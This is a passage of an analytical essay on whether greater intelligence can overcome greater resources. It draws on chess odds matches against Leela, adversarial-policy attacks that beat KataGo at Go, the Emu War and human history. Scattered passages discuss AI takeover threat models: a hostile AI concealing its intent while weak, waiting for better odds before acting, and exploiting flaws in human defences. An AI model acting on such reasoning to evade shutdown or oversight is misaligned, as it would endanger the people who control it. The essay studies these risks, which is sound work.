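Benjamin, then 60 and a former US champion, won because he also knew a long-standing weakness of chess programs: closed positions with symmetrical pawns. VnExpress's *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that he took the first two games by reaching such positions. Leela won one of the remaining six and drew the last from what the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* calls a losing endgame. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2. Kaufman's *Hikaru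 completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he then lost one at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

The most careful test took place on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 classical games at rook odds, with prize money to motivate the players. Leela ran on a home computer and moved at blitz speed, playing up to twelve games at once. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Under the Elo formula, that score is worth about 155 points above the opponents' average rating of 2166, which gives the report's "performance rating" of 2321.

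Every human who won had a Lichess accuracy of at least 97%, while some lost with 90–92%. The report concludes that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfection, which is a little too strong. Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, so someone who starts a rook ahead and never lets the lead shrink gets a high figure almost automatically. Still, the figures show that nobody lost much of the lead and won. The typical loser made one serious error that brought the game close, then several small ones.

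Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in March 2026 in which Leela played without its queen and the human played without a knight, a deficit at which a player would ordinarily resign. The project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. The bot took over 86% of the points in the first 300 games, so the organisers allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Xiong, a player rated over 2700 in blitz, won the prize after losing on his first day, and said that practice against the queen-odds bot had helped. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. It steered for blocked positions where the human could see no way to win without giving material back, and players often failed to win endgames when they were only about a piece ahead. On 21 March the project opened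 another challenge, at odds of two knights, which it expected only a player of about Xiong's class to win.

These results undermine much of titotal's. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* put the queen-odds bot's strength at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. Against a 2000-rated opponent, an 1100-rated player expects about one point in 180 games. Titotal's Lichess rating for longer games was 1600, which would still give him an expected score of only 9%. His 90% came against Stockfish playing without a queen, and Stockfish was not trying to exploit him. The break-even point therefore depends on the kind of skill as well as the amount. Stockfish and Leela are similarly strong in ordinary chess, but at queen odds Stockfish needs a far weaker human opponent than the Leela bot does to break even.

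Titotal's general point still holds. A lone king cannot beat a full army, and the odds bots offer handicaps as large as a queen and both rooks so that weaker players have a chance. A side that starts a queen down will lose to perfect play whatever it does, so its skill helps only if the other side makes mistakes. But nobody can say in advance how many mistakes a cleverer opponent could provoke, so a measured break-even point shows only what one particular program managed, not the most that skill can overcome.

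### Thinking time as a resource

All of Leela's best results came in games where the humans had little time. Leela Chess Zero calculated a performance rating for Leela of 2909 in the blitz games at rook odds against top-50 grandmasters, and 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. Leela played at blitz speed in both, so the difference of about 600 points should mainly reflect how much better people play when they have time to think. An extra rook was not enough for some of the world's best players with three minutes each, but the report estimates that at classical speed, with ninety minutes, a player of about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one of about 2600 with an extra knight.

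The 600 figure is probably too high. Twelve of the seventeen rook-odds players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. Leela also tends to underperform against weaker opponents, because it allows early draws that stronger players decline. Against the titled players alone, its performance rating was 2417, which reduces the gap to about 490. That is close to the usual estimate of 500 for the difference between blitz and classical play without odds.

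Some critics think the blitz games prove nothing. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, a forum discussion, objects that silly errors are too easy to make at such speeds, and asks for games of thirty minutes or an hour. Kaufman replies that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in longer games, but that titled players rarely agree to play them for small prizes. He says that humans lose partly because they blunder and partly because they are outplayed, and that losses at full queen odds usually involve a fairly obvious blunder. The two causes are hard to separate, since a player under constant pressure uses up his time and then blunders. The objection matters less for conflicts than for chess, because people in a crisis also make silly errors, and an opponent that can hurry them gains from it.

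Which side benefits from extra time depends on what each can do with it. Extra time saved the genius from the armed child, but in chess with pieces removed it helps the less intelligent side. The human can use another hour to look for traps, while Leela cannot use it to obtain a rook.

### What a chessboard leaves out

Titotal lists several features of the real world that chess lacks, including secret information, far more possible strategies, new technology, and defection and betrayal. He thinks they all favour the more intelligent side, but this is less clear for some of them.

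Chess players see the whole board and know that the game has begun. A reader replying to titotal objects that a malevolent AI would not announce itself while it was weak, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. Secrecy probably does favour the AI, which could choose when to start. But hidden information would also hamper the AI, since it might not know which of its messages people were reading or which apparent opportunities were traps. Games with hidden cards also leave more to luck than chess does, and luck helps the weaker player.

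Chess pieces never change sides, and outsiders may not help either player. In a real conflict, persuasion and bribery would help the cleverer side, as titotal says, but the ban on outside help works against the humans. The organisers of the Jerusalem match took care to prevent cheating, which in chess usually means consulting another engine. With an extra rook and Stockfish to suggest moves, almost anyone could beat Leela. Titotal similarly concludes that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might help them defeat a more intelligent one that does not. This favours humans only if they have such a system and can trust it, because the other side could win over an ally that may defect.

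A chess player can gain new pieces only by promoting pawns, and captured pieces leave the board. In shogi, the Japanese form of chess, a player can return captured pieces to the board as his own. Computers and bank accounts are more like shogi pieces, so a poor but skilful side could grow by taking them. Another of titotal's readers points out that in strategy video games where both sides build up their forces, human players reliably beat computer opponents that start with large extra resources given by the designers. Chess mostly leaves out this kind of growth, so it hides one of the main advantages of skill. However, the richer side can also build, and has more to build with, if it knows that it needs to.

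Chess players also take turns, whereas an AI that ran much faster than people could carry out many actions on a network while they were still discussing the first. Speed helps less where physical events set the pace, and titotal points out that it is hard for an AI to outthink a missile already heading for its servers. The rules of chess also don't let the human increase the handicap mid-game, but the people who run a computer system can often cut off some of an AI's access.

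Finally, an odds bot that loses a game can play another. Leela scored 71% in Jerusalem, an excellent tournament result, but lost five of its 31 games. An AI that expected people to shut it down after one failed attempt would have reason to wait for better odds of success than that, and so would people deciding whether to run an AI they could not shut down afterwards.

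## Go programs beaten by much weaker players

The humans who beat chess engines in the odds matches all began with extra material. In the board game Go, much weaker players have beaten top programs without a head start, and one player gave the program a large one.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and later programs are stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public.

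Like Leela, KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search looks further ahead the more visits it makes. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

### How the attacker learned

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, while the attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. To look ahead, the attacker predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network on each position. This is called grey-box access, because the attacker has access to the network's output for any position but not to the numbers inside the network.

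An attacker that started with random moves would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved to a stronger version, or allowed KataGo more visits, whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

The first attacker exploited the way a game ends, which is when both players pass. It lured KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games against the network without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a second attacker with a different method, which also worked against the unpatched one:

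| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With ten million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The researchers also tested it with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost, each taken from the last point at which it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

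The second attacker starts by building a small group of stones. KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of stones, and the attacker then encircles the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the group inside it, but it fails to do so in time. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

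*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such rings rarely occur in human games and reports a similar blind spot in three other strong programs: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art.

Apart from this trick, the attacker plays badly. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

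### A person who learned the method

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur ranking. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the program had enough points elsewhere. He also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits.

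Pelrine then let JBXKata005 start with three, five and nine extra stones on the board, and won at each handicap. A top human player with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent.

### Skill is not a single ranking

These results form a loop. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors.

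Elo ratings cannot describe a loop in which each player beats the next, because they place every player on one scale. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% against KataGo puts the attacker about 620 points above it. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4500 with only 512 visits, when the best human was rated 3845. The attacker's rating would then be above 5100, which implies that it would almost never lose to a person.

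A rating summarises results against the opponents a player usually meets. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of ordinary games but only 3% of games in which a ring appears, and that rings appear in one game in 10,000. Its average is

0.9999 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.03 ≈ 0.9989

The flaw barely affects that figure. But the program wins 3% of the time against an opponent who can produce a ring in every game. So an AI could be better than people at nearly everything, on average, and still have a weakness that lets a much less capable opponent beat it.

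Wang and colleagues had reason to expect that much weaker players would not beat a strong Go program. Earlier research had argued that loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer in games like Go as players improve. Self-play should also expose any flaw that is easy to find.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began to fix the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained network, even when KataGo used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

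Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was Wu's retraining, which had by then run for longer. The second was nine rounds of alternately training a defender and an attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups.

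| Defence | New attacker's win rate (program's visits) | Attacker's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's retraining, December 2023 | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Wu's retraining, December 2023 | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Wu's retraining, May 2024 | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
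| Vision transformer | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

All but one of these attackers used some form of ring. The exception, in the first row, got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing. Wu expanded KataGo's training to include positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December 2023 network. Their win rates against the May 2024 network fell to 0% and 3%, but a new ring attacker beat that network too.

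So blocking a known attack is much easier than blocking the next one. The variants look almost the same to a person, and an amateur can defend against them virtually every time. The defences did make attacks require more resources, and the 4% in the table suggests that nine rounds of training plus a deeper search can stop some attackers. The transformer result is weaker evidence than it looks, because that attacker had more than four times as much training as its target, but it does show that the convolutional design is not the only cause.

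*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two kinds of network and reports that the ring attacker's average success falls from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves other attack strategies to future work, and the results above suggest that an attacker trained against the new network would win more often.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers were already releasing larger networks, and nobody appears to have published a similar attack on those, so it is unclear whether current versions have the flaw.

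Tseng and colleagues hoped that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind in another two-player game. They made the programs somewhat harder to exploit, but a specially trained opponent still learned to win more than half its games against every one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for the algorithm behind DeepNash, another approach that Tseng and colleagues recommend. It used the algorithm to train a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version, opponents trained to exploit a frozen copy of the program gained about 1 unit a game against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. Because the game was so small, this is weak evidence about whether the method would protect a Go program.

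### Stupidity beating intelligence, or a search finding a flaw

The less skilled player won at the board, but much of the thinking behind the win came from the researchers who designed its training, as with the child whose gun someone else had bought and loaded. The ring attacker's full training took about a million practice games and as much computing as a single graphics processor does in some 2,200 days, or about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. With about a third of its training computation done, the attacker already won 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

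People had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before an automated search found them. So three years of ordinary play, some of it by professionals, had not revealed them. Such searches may come to need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that needs no trained attacker to look for situations where a program does badly.

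People can run such searches deliberately, which makes the result more useful to humanity than a lucky win would be. Once a search has found a flaw, someone like Pelrine can learn to exploit it. The result also depends on access, because the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked and lose games without consequence.

The developers of a dangerous AI would have even better access while it was still on their own computers. They could copy it, reset it after each trial and inspect its internals. If it escaped and then changed, they could practise only on the version they had kept, and attacks do not carry over well between systems. The attacker trained on KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine did far better against Leela Zero, presumably because he understood how the attack worked and could adapt it.

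Practice is also easier in Go than in a war. A practice game has the same rules as a real one, but nobody can rehearse a conflict with an AI a million times under real conditions. A simulation would help only if it reproduced the flaw that mattered.

KataGo also did not learn during its matches, so Pelrine could use the same trick in game after game. A hostile AI that survived its first defeat might change its behaviour before the next attempt. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go programs, updating them while attackers are still looking for a weakness. But humans might need to succeed only once if that let them shut the AI down for good.

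### Human gaps

People have exploitable weaknesses too, as the chess engines trained on human mistakes showed. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains partly against hand-made opponents with common human-like failings to learn to exploit poor play.

An AI could learn from large records of what people have written and done, though it cannot play a million games against a frozen copy of a person. It could then try the same approach on thousands of strangers, each encountering it for the first time. People learn from being cheated and warn one another, which KataGo could not do between games, but new people still fall for old and well-publicised frauds.

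Pelrine's handicap games count especially against the argument that humanity's resources would protect it from a smarter AI. JBXKata005 was the better Go player and started with nine extra stones, but it still lost to Pelrine, who knew about one flaw in its play. Humanity's weapons and factories are a similar head start. If an AI found a comparable flaw in how people defend themselves, they might lose to an attack that exploited it, even with enough weapons and factories to defeat the AI's ordinary strategies.

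## Humans against emus and chimpanzees

Writers on AI often turn to the history of humans and other apes for an example of conflict without the fixed rules of a game. A gorilla could easily kill an unarmed person, yet gorillas' survival depends on what people decide about logging, mining and national parks. Bostrom makes this comparison in his 2014 book, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls the possibility that humans will end up in the same position the "gorilla problem". Humans came to control what happens to other apes through intelligence, since they were never stronger. A machine as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above gorillas would therefore control what happened to humans.

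The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that humans are a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do not control the forests where both live. The author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a region controls the rest. The post suggests that there is a divide between humans and all other animals. If so, a small increase in intelligence helps a species little unless it takes the species across the divide, and nobody knows whether there is a second divide above us.

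### Three soldiers and 20,000 birds

Cegłowski's third example comes from Western Australia. In late 1932 about 20,000 emus reached the wheat farms around Campion, where they ate and trampled the crops and broke holes in the fences. Many of the farmers were First World War veterans whom the government had settled on poor land. They knew what machine guns could do and asked the defence minister, Sir George Pearce, to lend them some. He agreed, provided that soldiers fired the guns and the farmers paid for the ammunition. He also thought the birds would make good target practice.

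The army sent Major G.P.W. Meredith with a sergeant and a gunner. Australian Geographic's *Looking back* lists their equipment as two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds. On 2 November they found about 50 emus, out of range. Settlers tried to drive the birds towards the guns, but the emus split into small groups and ran. Perhaps a dozen died that day. Two days later the gunners hid near a dam and let more than 1,000 emus come close before firing. A gun jammed after about twelve kills, and the rest scattered. Meredith then mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck could not catch the emus, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to shoot.

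By 8 November the party had used 2,500 rounds to kill 200 emus, according to the historian Murray Johnson, quoted in Scientific American's *The Great Emu War*. That is twelve or thirteen rounds a bird. Other estimates of the number killed range from 50 to 500. Pearce withdrew the guns. The Auckland Star's *Win for Emus* (1932) reports that the prime minister, Joseph Lyons, assured parliament that the government was not paying for what one member called "this farce".

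Popular versions often stop there, but the farmers asked for help again and the soldiers returned on 13 November. By early December they were killing about 100 birds a week. Meredith claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds when the army recalled him on 10 December. That is exactly ten rounds per kill, which looks more like an estimate than a count. Even if the figure is right, he had killed about 5% of the emus. He also claimed that another 2,500 had died of their wounds, but that is doubtful. Still, a local newspaper, the *Coolgardie Miner*, wrote in 1935 that the guns had saved what remained of the wheat.

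Machine guns work best against a dense crowd, but emus scatter when frightened. They are also fast, and wounded birds often kept running, which led Meredith to compare them to tanks. The birds needed only to run away. The ornithologist Dominic Serventy joked that the emu command had evidently ordered guerrilla tactics, and Cegłowski repeats the joke in his Idle Words talk.

Cegłowski's argument depends on how hard the humans tried, and the Australians sent only three men with two guns and one useless truck against the emus. He describes motorised army units in fast pickup trucks and says that humans "using all their wiles and technology" can fail against less intelligent creatures. The Australians had both the better minds and the better weapons, so this was not a contest of intelligence against resources. It does show that a cleverer side with better weapons can still fail if it brings the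 wrong equipment, makes little effort and has little at stake.

### Bounties and fences

The government refused further requests for soldiers in 1934, 1943 and 1948. Instead, it paid bounties, as it had since the 1920s, and supplied the farmers with ammunition. Scientific American puts the toll at 57,034 emus in six months of 1934, nearly sixty times the number Meredith claimed. But the birds came back, and in September 1935 The Press' *Emus Invade Farm Lands* (1935) described thousands entering the north-eastern farming districts and new requests for machine guns. One district had already paid for more than 4,000 heads and needed four tons of wood to burn them. Hunters claimed bounties on about 284,700 more emus between 1945 and 1960.

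Australian Geographic calls the bounty the most effective measure, while Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops* says it had little effect on the population. *Bounty systems in vermin control* (Whitehouse, 1976) gives good reasons to accept the second view. Over nearly thirty years, the number of emu bounties paid each year stayed roughly constant, whatever the size of the payment. If hunting had been shrinking the population, claims should eventually have fallen. Hunters also go where animals are plentiful and easy to shoot, which may be far from the damaged crops, and many of the animals they kill would have died that year anyway. Whitehouse worked for the state's Agriculture Protection Board, which ran the rival method, fencing, but he found that bounties had failed in many countries. In New Zealand, the only effect of a bounty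 on possums was to spread them around the country.

Fences worked better, and some were already standing in 1932. The state had built them between 1902 and 1907 to keep out rabbits, according to DPIRD (2024), the department that now manages them. Bradby (2014) writes that the government maintained them rather haphazardly until the early 1950s, then added sections around the north-eastern wheatbelt because the fences worked against migrating emus. The state's agriculture minister said in *Emu fences damaged* (1960) that parts of the system gave excellent protection, and that hunters travelling illegally along the fence had caused the serious damage. Researchers also tested poison, and Gooding and Long based their advice to farmers in *Control of the emu* (1961) partly on those experiments.

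The largest test of the fences came in the winter of 1976, when hunger drove emus south-west in the greatest migration of recent times. Sexton (1976), in *Emus on the move*, reports that the fences stopped them at the edge of the wheatbelt, where an estimated 50,000 birds gathered, two and a half times as many as in 1932. Leg bands from marked emus support this account. According to *The Management of the Emu Dromaius novaehollandiae in Western Australia*, a history of emu control by the Department of Fisheries and Wildlife, Western Australia, none of the recovered bands came from inside the fences.

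The farmers' aim was to protect wheat, and a fence did that without anyone having to chase or shoot emus. The emus never found a general way past it. The barrier is about 1,209 km long today, and according to DPIRD's *State Barrier Fence*, it still protects crops from large migrations, though its main purpose is now to keep out wild dogs. The emus also did well if the measure is survival, since Australia has at least 600,000 of them and protects them by law.

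This history fits Gray's claim, in his reply for MIRI, that repeated encounters favour the more adaptive side. He points out that people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and later with traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed a gene that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same, until there are too few females to sustain the population. Rats and mosquitoes are still with us, so his examples show that people's methods improved more than they show that people won, and the fence is a stronger example than either.

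But the Australians took more than twenty years to improve the fences, and they could wait because losing to the emus did them little harm. After the soldiers left Campion, the emus did nothing to stop the Australians from trying again, whereas people who defeated a hostile AI's first attempt might shut it down.

Whitehouse also describes how a species can lose to humans without a battle. Virginia paid for dead wolves for more than two centuries without getting rid of them. Settlement finally did, as people took over the land. Gorillas are similarly losing forest to people who have nothing against them.

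### Were early humans any more powerful than chimpanzees?

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, accepts that humans now dominate chimpanzees but disputes the explanation. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes a passage from his book *Better without AI*, in which he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution and without any rise in innate intelligence. He says the same of the industrial revolution. On this account, human dominance comes from what societies built up over time, rather than from individual brains as the gorilla argument claims.

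Vinding (2020) takes a similar view in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He says the leap has unfolded gradually since the first humans appeared, rather than soon after their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and has sped up in recent centuries. He attributes it to cultural evolution as much as to biology.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success to culture, because learning from one another lets useful methods build up over many lifetimes. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860–61. On the way back, the explorers ran short of food and ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had ordinary human brains but lacked this local knowledge, so they did not prepare the fern properly, and both leaders died. A third man, John King, survived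 because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

Experiments with children also support Henrich. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

That result also limits Chapman's objection, since the ability to learn from others is itself a feature of the brain. Human brains are about three times as heavy as those of chimpanzees. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. After nine months she still could not speak, though the boy had begun to copy her noises. Imitating a method well usually means understanding what each step is for, so one commenter on the forum post goes too far in claiming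 that individual humans and chimpanzees have virtually the same intelligence and differ only in imitation.

A simple model shows how a modest difference in learning can become a huge difference in power. Suppose that each generation retains a share f of what the previous one knew and adds a fixed amount of new knowledge, a. If K is the stock of knowledge, then

K in the next generation = f × K + a

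The stock of knowledge levels off at a / (1 − f). A species that retains half of what it knew ends up with 2a, one that retains 90% with 10a, and one that retains 99% with 100a. The last species ends up knowing fifty times as much as the first, though its members are no more inventive. It would need about 100 generations to get from nothing to 63% of its ceiling, or around 2,500 years for humans.

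Real cultures are less orderly than the model. The rate of invention rises with population and existing knowledge, and isolated groups can lose skills, as Henrich argues the Tasmanians did after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. But under the model, both sides can be partly right, because better brains may have been necessary for f to be high, while most of the resulting power appeared much later.

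### The animals that disappeared

Chapman's dates look too late. People reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago, and by about 40,000 years ago most of its largest land animals had died out. These included *Diprotodon*, a relative of the wombat that weighed more than two tonnes, and *Genyornis*, a flightless bird several times as heavy as an emu. In the Americas, mammoths, giant ground sloths and native horses disappeared towards the end of the last ice age, when people were spreading across both continents. None of these people had writing or metal tools.

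Scientists still argue about how much hunting and how much a changing climate contributed to these extinctions. Sandom and colleagues (2014) compared losses of large mammals worldwide and found that they matched the history of human arrival much better than they matched shifts in climate. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost fewer. The causes in Australia are especially hard to settle because the dates are uncertain.

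The clearest case is New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300 and found nine species of moa, flightless birds the largest of which weighed over 200 kg. All nine were extinct within roughly two centuries. The human population at the time was probably no more than a few thousand, and they had no guns.

People with snares, dogs and hand weapons wiped out the moa, a group of large flightless birds, while soldiers with machine guns barely reduced the emu population. The moa had nowhere else to go, bred slowly and had never met a ground predator like a human. Emus breed faster, range across a continent and had lived with human hunters for tens of thousands of years. People also hunted moa and took their eggs throughout the islands year after year, whereas Meredith's soldiers had only a month.

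The extinctions suggest that humans could overwhelm many other species long before farming or cities. They are consistent with the idea that culture made the difference, because spears, controlled fire and ocean-going canoes are all products of accumulated learning. They do not show that humans could control those species, since destroying a species takes less power than managing it and can happen unintentionally. The moa hunters, for example, presumably did not intend to wipe out the moa.

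Chimpanzees and gorillas survived all this, so Chapman could be nearly right about them, even though he is wrong about large animals in general.

### How far the comparison reaches

The comparison with chimpanzees still supports a link between intelligence and power over very long periods. Humans gained their lead over some 300,000 years, or about 12,000 generations, as populations whose members learned from one another. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a single new mind would do against an established society within a month or a year.

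It also leaves out the resources that matter most with AI. No gorilla trained humans, owned their food supply or had the ability to switch them off. Vinding adds that chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, whereas people can understand any future intelligence in physical and computational terms. This understanding is limited, since knowing how Stockfish works does not help an amateur guess its next move. But people can at least work out that a computer needs electricity, while no chimpanzee could work out what a logging company needs.

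### Starting with the library

A new AI might not need thousands of generations to build up knowledge, because it can learn from what people have already written. Gray argues that AI systems could start with all of humanity's accumulated knowledge and quickly pass each new insight or skill to every copy. To show how much experience a machine could absorb, he imagines a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years, or about 100,000 visits. Britain's National Health Service handles that many in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from a year of its records would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of medical practice.

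In the simple model, an AI would start with a large K. Copying a program loses nothing, so f would be close to 1, and each generation would be very short. If the long delay in human history came mainly from having to collect and preserve knowledge, the AI would skip most of that delay.

People facing an AI could draw on the same books as the AI, as well as their own experts and probably other AI systems. This weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, who had nothing similar. Several readers of the forum post add that the big step was from hardly accumulating knowledge at all to accumulating it reliably, and that humans have already taken it. An AI might accumulate knowledge faster, but that would not necessarily open a second gap as wide as the first. Greater speed could still be enough for the AI to win. One of those readers imagines waking for only one day a month while everyone else carries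 on, and expects to be overwhelmed by developments after a few such days.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* raises a deeper doubt by comparing large models to earlier means of passing on and organising knowledge. Such technologies depend on humans, who observe a changing world, revise their ideas and set new goals. Without that innovation, there would be nothing worth imitating. An AI that only rearranged existing knowledge would have a large K but add little of its own. The argument is strong against a system that only summarises text, but weaker against one that can write a program, run it, see what went wrong and try again, because that system is already learning something that wasn't in the existing knowledge.

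Books also leave things out. A commenter with a physics degree doubts that the degree would help much in making bronze, and Burke and Wills would have needed a good description of how to prepare nardoo. An AI could fill some of these gaps by asking people, but it could fill others only by doing experiments, which take time and equipment.

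## Small armies that conquered and strong states that lost

Unlike emus, both sides in a war between people can plan campaigns and recruit allies. One side often has many times as many soldiers as the other. These wars weren't experiments, so they don't give a precise break-even point like the one for playing chess without a rook. But a few hundred people have brought down empires, and some of the world's strongest states have given up wars against poor ones.

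### How much quality makes up for numbers

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two formulas for how armies wear each other down. Let A and B be the number of fighters on each side, and let a and b be the number of opponents one fighter on each side puts out of action per minute.

In hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front, people fight one against one while those at the back wait their turn. Side A then loses b fighters for every a that side B loses, and the sides are evenly matched when

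a × A = b × B

This is the linear law. With guns on open ground, every fighter can shoot at any opponent, so side A loses b × B fighters a minute and side B loses a × A. The sides are evenly matched when both lose the same fraction of their strength each minute. That means (b × B) / A = (a × A) / B, or

a × A² = b × B²

Under the square law, numbers matter more because the larger side fires more shots and spreads its losses over more people.

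Suppose 200 people fight 8,000, who outnumber them 40 to 1. Each of the 200 must be 40 times as effective as an opponent to break even under the linear law, and 1,600 (40²) times as effective under the square law. If all the fighters were equally effective, the square law predicts that the 8,000 would kill all 200 and lose only two or three of their own.

A good plan can reduce how much better the smaller side's fighters need to be. If the 200 can fight their enemies as forty separate groups of 200, one after another, the square law requires a × 200² = 40 × b × 200², so each fighter needs to be only 40 times as effective as an enemy instead of 1,600. Lanchester used the same reasoning to explain Nelson's plan at Trafalgar, which was to cut the enemy fleet in two and overwhelm one part before the other could help.

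The formulas fit real battles poorly. J. H. Engel (1954) matched the square law closely to American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, but he had no daily record of Japanese losses. The battle was also unusual because nearly all the Japanese defenders fought until they died. Lucas and Turkes (2004) had daily figures for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, two large Second World War battles. Neither law fitted well, and neither was consistently better. One likely reason is that a and b change during a battle as people tire, take cover or run away. The laws can show how much being outnumbered can hurt an army, but they cannot predict who will win.

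### 168 men at Cajamarca

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a small AI might take over the world without overwhelming strength, because small European forces once took over large parts of it very quickly. His most extreme example is Peru.

Francisco Pizarro reached the highland town of Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 Spaniards. Sixty-two of them had horses, and the party had a few small cannons and perhaps a dozen handguns. The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, had just defeated his half-brother in a civil war and was camped nearby with an army that historians usually put at 40,000 or more. Pizarro assured Atahualpa that he came in peace and invited him to meet in the town square.

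Atahualpa came on 16 November with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed or lightly armed. The Spaniards were hiding in the buildings around the square. A friar told Atahualpa to accept Christianity and gave him a religious book, which he threw to the ground. The Spaniards then fired their cannons and charged on horseback into the crowd, which could not get out through the narrow exits. They killed thousands of people, captured Atahualpa and, by their own account, lost no Spaniard.

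If about 8,000 people came into the square, a high estimate, the numbers are close to those in Lanchester's example. Steel swords and armour made the Spaniards far more dangerous than men with clubs and slings, and a rider could knock people down and outrun them. But Atahualpa had agreed to a meeting and did not know he would be attacked, many of the victims were not fighting, and the army outside the town never joined in. The Spaniards could therefore win without each being 1,600 times as good a fighter, or even 40 times.

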